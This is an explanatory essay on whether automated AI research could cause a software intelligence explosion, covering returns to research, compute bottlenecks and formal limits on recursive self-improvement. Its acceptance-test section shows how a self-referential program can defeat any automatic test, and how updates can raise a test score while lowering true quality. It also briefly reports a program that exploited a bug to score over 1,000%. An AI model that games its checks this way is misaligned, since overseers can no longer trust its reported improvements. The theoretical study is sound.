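Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, assumes an AI system that can do every task in AI research. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the chips that trained a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson guess that this workforce would double the efficiency of AI software every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote.

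After that, progress could speed up or die down. To judge which is more likely, they estimate the returns to research, meaning how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If this number is more than 1, each doubling of software provides more than enough extra labour to produce the next.

They call this number $r$, but it isn't the growth exponent $r$. With $R$ for research effort, Jones's equation gives software a proportional growth rate of

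$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, $g_A$ and $g_R$, the right-hand side must stay constant. That requires $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, so

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The returns are therefore $\lambda/\beta$, while the growth exponent for automated research is $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Both exceed 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, so the historical ratio can show whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. For example, returns of 1.2 could come from $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which give an exponent of 1.1, or from values half as large, which give 1.05.

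Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days and, as in Eth and Davidson's calculations, there is no duplicated effort ($\lambda = 1$). With returns of 1.2, each doubling needs $2^{1/1.2} = 1.78$ times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers do the work, so it takes 0.89 times as long. With returns of 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long.

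| Doubling | AI researchers | Research needed (returns 1.2) | Days | Research needed (returns 0.8) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.78 | 26.7 | 2.38 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.17 | 23.8 | 5.66 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.66 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 32 | 60 |

With returns of 1.2, software efficiency would double infinitely many times within 275 days, or within about 535 days if $\lambda$ were 0.5 instead of 1. With returns of 0.8, there is no date by which this would happen, but efficiency would still double six times in the first year, reaching 64 times its starting level, so progress that eventually slows can look much like an explosion at first.

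### What the estimates say

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, which compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in each field. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists later estimates by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate by | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
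| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | Epoch AI | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Epoch AI | 3.5 | |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.8 | |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges extend below 1. The measures of research effort are also crude. A count of vision researchers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and a count of staff at AI companies leaves out academic work.

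Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures. Better prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might double the returns. Efficiency also leaves out new abilities, and counting these might double the returns again, bringing the estimate to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because the historical gains came while researchers had growing computing power. These adjustments are judgements, and they are about as large as the differences between the estimates. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

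Growth might become explosive even if returns to software research are below 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption that software progress must sustain itself. In their model, advances in one research sector help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. When they simulated complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, a singularity followed within six years. Unlike the explosion Eth and Davidson describe, this one depends on the rest of the economy.

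Tadepalli keeps hardware fixed but objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher. Tadepalli separates *efficiency*, the work that a unit of computing does on tasks AI can already perform, from *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can perform. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI still can't do. If only capability improves, the artificial workforce doesn't grow, and the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

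Efficiency has recently grown by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff by 0.86, so the returns on efficiency are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, which gives returns of 3.45.

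Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, because the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. The capability estimate also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which is questionable. For example, choosing the next experiment may take a researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last tasks to be automated.

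### When researchers have to queue for chips

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. If a company's chips can run only 100 experiments at a time, most of the ideas from a million extra researchers would have to wait to be tested. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists computing power for experiments as a possible limit, along with data and hard-to-automate tasks.

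The force of this objection depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the **elasticity of substitution**, $\sigma$. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing to labour by $\sigma$%. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. With research computing $K$, labour $L$ and equal weights, a standard formula for research effort is

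$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Suppose research starts with one unit each of labour and compute, and labour then increases a millionfold while compute stays fixed. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the increase approaches a thousandfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, however many more researchers are added.

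Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the familiar condition $\lambda > \beta$ applies. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $\lambda$ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in the formula. For example, if computing had a weight of two-thirds, $\lambda/\beta$ would have to exceed 3, and in the table it does so only for logic-puzzle solvers. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\beta$ would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

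One study estimated $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of its model gave 2.58, which would make labour and computing good substitutes. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and would mean that labour and computing are almost perfect complements. Both versions used the same data, and their results differ because they define a unit of research computing differently.

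Suppose that over several years wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest models need 100 times as many calculations to train. A company responds by buying 100 times as much research computing per employee.

- Counted in calculations, labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to computing, and the company uses 100 times as much computing per employee. The elasticity is $\ln 100/\ln 20 \approx 1.5$, so the two look like substitutes.
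- Counted in full-size experiments, each one costs ten times as much as before, while wages have only doubled. The company still runs the same number per employee. Its choice hasn't responded to the change in relative prices at all, so the elasticity is 0 and the two look like complements.

Which count is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models, and the spending data don't show whether they can. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

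Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the queue for compute. The researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and work on prompting and scaffolds, which need less compute. They could also rely on small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that any given experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments if the company also uses the better algorithms to train stronger models, because the largest run still takes the same share of the chips.

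Some research also has to happen in sequence, regardless of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the usual practice of inferring an explosion from historical growth rates, which assumes extra researchers can always work in parallel.

Training is the most obvious case, since it takes months to train a leading model, while the tenth doubling in the earlier example takes only 11 days with returns of 1.2. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, as in Forethought's estimate of the effect of retraining. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient cuts a two-month run to 20 days and still trains a model with ten times as much effective compute.

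### Progress that appears only at scale

All these estimates depend on a figure for how fast algorithms have improved, and the usual figure may partly reflect growth in computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their main model assumed that better algorithms save the same proportion of computing at every scale. They had tested for changes in the scaling exponents and judged the effect negligible.

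Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the factor of 22,000 came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs still left the total below 100.

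The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage widens because its loss falls more steeply as computing grows. For example, if reducible loss fell as $C^{-0.10}$ for one design and $C^{-0.08}$ for another, the second would need $C^{1.25}$ units of computing to match the first at $C$. The first design's advantage would be $C^{0.25}$, which rises tenfold whenever computing rises 10,000-fold.

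Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold when they extrapolate to training runs of about $10^{22}$ calculations. The trend among notable models had reached that level by 2023, though the largest runs that year were bigger. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the better balance between parameters and data that followed Chinchilla accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Changes to the transformer since 2017 made almost no difference to the slope, which fits Liu and Gore's view that better transformer designs do not change the exponents.

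The extrapolation is long, because none of the models had more than 29 million parameters. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data. But the two changes still made up most of the total when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction.

Estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ therefore depend on which older design is used for comparison. A company that trained the same modern design every year with more and more computing, and invented nothing, would appear to improve its algorithms by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. With Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, the estimated returns would be about 0.57 in the first case and zero in the second, and zero would be the correct value on fixed hardware.

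Other evidence points to substantial progress without larger scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this gain doesn't include the switch from LSTMs. The target loss also stayed the same, so the gain can't come from aiming at ever larger models. The result doesn't show whether researchers could have found these improvements without the growing computing budgets of those years.

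If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, the gains from adding capacity and from improving the algorithm depend on each other. The transformer was far more useful to a company that could keep enlarging its models, and enlarging a model helped more if it was a transformer. A system that only adds capacity can improve only at the rate its original algorithm allows for each increase in computing power. If it instead improves only its algorithms, it can still use methods that suit its current scale, but their advantage won't widen as it would with more computing power.

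Such a system might also overlook the best ideas. An algorithm that works well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, which weakens Eth and Davidson's case for relying on small experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper scaling slope by comparing very small models of several sizes. Automated researchers could do the same, provided the trend held at sizes they couldn't test.

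### Testing it directly

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes equal gains at every scale in its main estimate of algorithmic progress. It also describes a way to test this assumption, which is to measure how much better models trained on a fixed budget become over time and repeat the measurement for budgets of very different sizes. Larger gains at larger budgets would show that progress depends on scale.

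An experimenter could measure the elasticity of substitution by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing the improvements they find. Using AI agents would make this easier, because the number of agents and the number of chips could be varied separately. Each improvement would then need a test in a much larger model, which only a few companies can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask AI companies to publish figures they could already collect. These include the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

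In the meantime, they used public data to estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require AI research to become at least 15% more productive with each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived has been about 9% per point, so the feedback loop is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli's result, which concerns where the process leads as AI takes over more of the research. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity gains. If those reports are too generous, as Anthropic suspects of its own survey, the loop is further from the threshold than the estimate suggests.

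## Formal limits on recursive improvement

Mathematical limits hold only where their assumptions do, but unlike estimates of the returns to AI research, they won't change as better data comes in. Some apply to only one kind of system. The learnability theorem applies to learners that enlarge themselves, the obstacle from Löb's theorem to programs that require proof, and the frozen-model ceiling to agents that rewrite their scaffolds. The more general results concern either a system's ability to recognise improvements or how much it can gain without outside help.

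### A program that defeats its acceptance test

An ideal acceptance test would always reach a decision, accept only real improvements (reliability), and accept all of them (completeness). Moser and colleagues prove that no such test exists for programs in general.

The proof needs only a crude measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the present program, which outputs 0 and so scores 0, and let $V$ be any acceptance test that always reaches a decision.

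1. Write a candidate program $q$ that contains $V$ and $p$ and can obtain its own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists.
2. When $q$ runs, it asks $V$ whether $q$ should replace $p$. Because $V$ always reaches a decision, $q$ always gets an answer.
3. If the answer is yes, $q$ outputs 0. If the answer is no, $q$ outputs 1.
4. Suppose $V$ accepts $q$. Then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so $V$ is not reliable.
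5. Suppose $V$ rejects $q$. Then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$, so $V$ is not complete.

The same construction works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. In the digit classifier example, $q$ would read digits well if the test rejected it and label every picture 7 if the test accepted it.

Much of this follows from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once $p$ is fixed, "better than $p$" is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but their proof also produces the program that defeats the test. They use the same idea to show that no procedure can always do the easier task of picking one improvement from an endless list of proposals that contains at least one, even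 if the procedure can read the code that generates the list.

A test for self-improvements is reliable if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a test can be reliable by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change. A Gödel machine makes its test reliable by requiring a proof that a change is an improvement, but every test that requires such a proof misses infinitely many real improvements.

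Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. Suppose a test flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. A second test could work through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the first test accepts, and accept whenever it is at least half. This second test would be perfect and use no randomness, and such a test cannot exist. Keeping the test secret helps against a particular proposer, which can't write $q$ without access to $V$. But $q$ still exists, and a proposer can gradually learn to predict a secret test from its decisions.

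The theorem doesn't strictly apply to physical computers, because it assumes programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A real machine has finite memory, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle one could detect the repetition. This is infeasible in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states. But real acceptance tests mostly fail for simpler reasons. The program that scored more than 1,000% accuracy in the STOP experiments did so by exploiting a bug, which didn't require self-reference.

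The theorem also covers only automatic tests. It leaves room for human judgement without showing that people would judge any better.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). No computable procedure, including the agent's own, can reliably and completely certify that an agent has AGI, so the paper calls self-improvement based on such certification ill-posed. This is a minor obstacle, because a system can keep improving without certifying that it is generally intelligent.

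### What a time limit restores

Real acceptance tests have time limits. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and the test considers at most $B$ proposals. The test can run the current program and each proposal for $T$ steps, then choose the first proposal with a higher score. If generating proposals has a time limit too, this procedure always stops. It chooses only a proposal that raises the score, and it always finds one if any of the proposals considered does so.

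The program $q$ is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole test to compute the test's decision, and that takes more than $T$ steps. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0, so the test correctly rejects it.

This guarantee covers only the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true score. In a version with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but always takes slightly too long. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another.

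| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score on the test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The final program solves half as many tasks as the first, although every update passed the test and nothing was designed to trick it. If users have no use for late answers, the test measures the right thing and the updates are real improvements. If late answers matter, a single test with a longer time limit would expose the damage, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a larger budget. Nobody knows how quickly quality could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of retests.

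Unlike the limit in the impossibility theorem, this drift can happen on any physical machine, because it requires only an incomplete test. Similarly, in the ELITE experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on the tasks used for selection did not carry over to other benchmarks.

The guarantee for limited tests extends to an agent that acts in an environment only if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and a fixed number of moves, and the test can compute the exact probability of every possible outcome. A board game can meet these conditions, but customer service cannot, because the test has no way to compute the exact probability of what a customer will say.

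In practice, the quality of the test matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues rank the signals in their survey from strongest to weakest, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

A few tests can sometimes guarantee correct behaviour on every input. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies this as the question of when a system can stop relying on a teacher. In one example, the system has to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. The system is given in advance that the rule picks some of the number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if an odd number of the chosen digits are 1.

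Suppose the true rule picks the last two digits, but the system has guessed that the rule picks only the third digit from the right.

| Number | Binary | True rule | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong guess passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. Testing 1, 2 and 4 instead would have revealed the whole rule, because each of these numbers has a single 1 among its last three binary digits. The system would then have needed no more answers from the teacher.

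This works because the system knows what form the rule takes. Lu proves that no procedure can always work out a sufficient set of tests from the code alone, even to tell two programs apart. Suppose such a procedure existed, and consider two programs. The first always outputs 0. The second takes a number $t$ and outputs 1 if some other program, $e$, stops within $t$ steps, and 0 otherwise. If $e$ never stops, the two programs behave identically. If $e$ stops, a sufficient set of tests must include a value of $t$ for which they differ. Running the second program on each test in the set would therefore show whether $e$ ever stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, a question known as the halting problem.

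Like the theorem on acceptance tests, this limit applies to methods that must work for all programs. Engineers can often prove what they need to know about a particular program.

### Can a closed system become more complex?

Limits on how much a system can improve itself usually concern closed systems, which receive no information from outside. In a mailing-list message, *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Matt Mahoney asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in this strict sense, with agents that work out their improvements for themselves. He excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve and agents that change at random while an external measure selects the best.

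In 2010, Mahoney gave a formal argument that Yampolskiy summarises in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. It uses **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. Mahoney considered a series of programs $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ in which each program outputs the next and does better than the one before it at a fixed goal. He showed that the programs' complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

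The reason is simple. Anyone who has $P_1$ and the number $n$ can reproduce $P_n$ by running $P_1$ to get $P_2$, running $P_2$ to get $P_3$, and so on. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + \text{smaller terms}$$

If $P_1$ has a complexity of 10,000 bits, a billion rounds of self-improvement add about 30 bits and a little overhead.

A trivial series of programs meets the definition. Suppose the goal is to output large numbers, and program $P_n$ outputs $n \times t$ at time $t$. To produce its successor, $P_n$ copies itself with $n$ raised by one. Each program then outputs larger numbers than the one before it, and the series can continue indefinitely. It would fail the strict test for recursion, however, because the rule for making the next program never changes.

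Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's result to mean that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That follows only if gaining knowledge means gaining complexity, and a program can become far more capable without becoming more complex.

### Why short programs can have great ability

A short program can play any two-player board game perfectly if the game always ends and hides nothing from the players. It tries every legal move, then every reply to each move, and continues until every line of play has ended. It works backwards from the results to choose a move with the best outcome it can guarantee. The code takes perhaps a page, not counting the rules of the game.

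In noughts and crosses, a program that searches exhaustively finishes almost at once, because there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board. In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about $10^{172}$ arrangements. A computer that examined $10^{18}$ arrangements a second would need about $10^{154}$ seconds to examine them all. Any practical Go program plays worse than exhaustive search would with unlimited time, but much better than exhaustive search does in an afternoon. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, so it captures none of the practical program's advantage.

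A commenter in the online discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes this point with AlphaZero. The program has almost the same complexity after one game of self-play as after $10^{20}$ games, because a few characters specifying the number of games are enough to turn one description into the other. Those characters correspond to the $\log_2 n$ in Mahoney's bound. Everything AlphaZero gained from self-play is therefore consistent with that bound, as long as a short, fixed program generates its random numbers.

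Higher complexity can even indicate worse performance. Another commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program needs less data and predicts better. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an online essay, adds that a few million random changes to a system would raise its complexity enormously but serve no purpose.

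Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites itself and the new version can. Then the original program could solve the problem after all, with the rewriting as part of its solution. The argument is fair about what a program can do eventually, but it would also make all learning and growth impossible in the same sense. The essay compares the argument to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

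In the late 1940s, John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount, he concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler ones, while machines above it can build others of equal or greater "complication". He used "complication" to mean a machine's "potentiality to do things", which is closer to ability than to description length.

In one sense, ability does require complexity. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Running any predictor $p$ and always writing the opposite of its prediction produces a sequence that $p$ never learns. The program that writes this sequence is only slightly longer than $p$. A predictor that learns every sequence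 of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$.

Together with Mahoney's bound, this limits closed systems. A system that starts with 10,000 bits would need about $2^{1000}$ rounds of self-improvement to be able to learn every sequence of complexity up to 11,000 bits. But few tasks require a system to learn every such sequence, including sequences designed to defeat it. Legg notes that a simple predictor can learn any string that repeats forever, however complex the string is. AI systems are also not closed. They take in text, pictures and test results, which can add far more than a logarithmic number of bits.

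### Training on one's own output

A language model that trains only on text it has written is an almost closed system. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this kind of training has no tendency to improve the model. Let $Q$ be the probabilities with which the model produces different texts, and let $R$ be the same for its successor. If the successor trains on unlimited text from $Q$ in the usual way, its expected loss is

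$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The first term is the entropy of $Q$, or how unpredictable the old model's text is, and the successor can't change it. The second term measures how far $R$ is from $Q$. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

With limited text, each copy is imperfect and the errors accumulate. Suppose a model answers a question with "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and each new generation copies the frequencies in 100 answers sampled from the previous one. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two random answers differ, which starts at 0.5. With $N$ samples, this chance falls on average by a fraction $1/N$ each generation. With 100 samples, it averages 0.495 after one generation and half its original value after 69. Eventually every answer is the same, either "cat" or "dog" by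 chance. Zenil and colleagues stress that this describes pure copying, which is only one way to use generated data.

Enough outside information would prevent this. In their model, each generation mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of the true probabilities into its own, which multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha_t$.

| Generation | Outside share | Error left | Outside share, shrinking faster | Error left |
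|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/8 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The outside share shrinks to zero in both series, but only the first series removes the whole error, because its shares add up to infinity. With limited samples, the random sampling errors disappear too if the number of samples times the outside share also grows without limit. A system can therefore rely almost entirely on its own output in the long run, provided outside corrections never fade too quickly.

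The outside signal can come from sources other than data. In AlphaZero's self-play, it comes from the rules of the game. For a model that proposes proofs or code, it can come from a proof checker or the measured speed of a program. Zenil and colleagues argue that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", meaning building explicit structures such as programs or equations and testing them. A neural network can do this under their definition, and agents that edit code and run it on tests already do much of it. Their limit rules out improvement through pure self-imitation, but it doesn't apply to most of the systems researchers build.

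According to a related theorem, the data-processing inequality, no calculation can increase the information that a set of data contains about the outside world. But a system may have used very little of that information. Suppose a list of 1,024 entries contains a single 1, and the system needs to find its position. The list contains the full ten bits needed to specify the position. A system that has read half the list has gained 5.5 bits on average, and it gains the rest by reading on. Self-improvement can speed up this process without violating the theorem. It can also help a system work out more of what follows from the axioms of mathematics, since those consequences are already implicit in the axioms.

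### What self-revision can compute

Lu asks more broadly which problems a self-revising system could ever solve, given unlimited time. The system can consult a resource $A$, such as a database. The set $\mathcal{C}(A)$ contains every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to $A$ can answer correctly for every input. Lu proves that if every revision is a computation that uses only $A$, the system can never solve a problem outside $\mathcal{C}(A)$, even if it rewrites its tests and the code that makes the revisions.

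The proof uses a fixed program that simulates the self-revising system. The program stores the system's current version as data, carries out each revision in turn and then runs the resulting version. It can therefore solve anything the self-revising system can, so no amount of self-revision on an ordinary computer will solve the halting problem.

The limit applies to physical computers but is extremely loose. For an ordinary computer, $\mathcal{C}(A)$ includes perfect play in every finite board game and finding every mathematical proof up to any given length. Lu emphasises that the theory sets no ceiling on practical gains. An agent could keep adding answers to a table and respond quickly to more and more questions without leaving $\mathcal{C}(A)$.

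New resources can extend the set even if the code stays the same. If an agent gains access to a source $E$ that answers questions no program with $A$ could answer, it can answer them by passing them to $E$. A finite file cannot extend the set, however large it is, because a programmer could have included its contents in the original program. Downloading such a file can therefore greatly increase a system's Kolmogorov complexity without changing $\mathcal{C}(A)$.

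A system can't learn some facts by rewriting itself because it lacks the necessary information. For example, if a person privately chooses one of two goals and nothing else reveals the choice, the system can't know which goal it is, however it rewrites itself. Lu points out that this doesn't make people necessary for self-improvement in general. One truthful message about the goal is enough, and the system may be able to find out in some other way.

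A system that may keep changing its answers can solve the halting problem in a weaker sense. Asked whether a program ever stops, it can answer "no" while it runs the program and switch to "yes" if the program stops. Each answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. But as long as the answer is "no", there is no general way to tell whether it is final.

Lu also ran a small experiment on self-revision within a fixed $\mathcal{C}(A)$. Learners asked a teacher questions to find rules like the one about binary digits, but with 12 digits, and were scored on how many answers they could already be sure of while still asking. Partway through, the kinds of numbers they usually met changed. After that, a learner with a fixed way of choosing questions could be sure of 9% of answers on average, compared with 50% for one that revised its way of choosing. Another fixed method, a simple hand-made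 rule, reached 53% in about a tenth of the computing time.

### Is there a fastest program?

Even if self-improvement can't extend what a system can compute in principle, it can still make the system faster. Two classical results appear to conflict on how much faster the system can become.

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding the factors of a number. It divides its time among all possible programs as the Gödel machine's proof searcher does, halving a program's share for each extra bit of length, and checks whatever they output. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on its running time as

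$$2^{\,l(p^*)} \times t^*$$

where $p^*$ is the fastest program for the problem, $l(p^*)$ is its length in bits, and $t^*$ is the time it takes to run plus the time to check its answer.

The factor $2^{l(p^*)}$ does not depend on the size of the numbers to be factored. So if a self-improving system finds a better factoring program, Levin's search will be slower than that program only by a constant factor. Self-improvement therefore has nothing left to achieve on such problems if constant factors are ignored. But the constant is about $10^{301}$ for a 1,000-bit program, so ignoring it leaves out nearly everything that matters in practice about a better program.

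*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduces the factor to 5 and removes the need for easily checked answers. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs of a program's correctness and running time, then gives most of its time to the best program it has found. The enormous constant is now added to the running time instead of multiplying it. By the formula in Chedid's summary, this constant is upwards of $10^{300}$ steps for a proof 1,000 bits long.

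Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967, by contrast, shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that takes, for example, only the logarithm of the time on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program needs $2^{1024}$ steps for some large input, the second needs 1,024 and the third might need ten. A self-improving system could in theory keep making such improvements forever.

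Levin's result and Blum's are compatible because they concern different problems. Blum's problems are artificial, and their answers are not easy to check, so Levin's guarantee is of no use for them. Hutter's algorithm covers these problems without contradicting Blum's result because it searches only programs that can be proved correct.

Blum's theorem is less useful to a self-improving system than it seems. For the problems it covers, every program has a faster alternative, but Blum proved in 1971 that no general procedure can turn each program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. Even when a faster program is found, the exceptions might include every input small enough for a physical computer to process.

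Physics sets the firmest limits on a physical system. Yampolskiy cites work on how the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict computation. These limits apply to every computer, whatever program it runs, but he adds that we are obviously far from running out of matter to build more computers.
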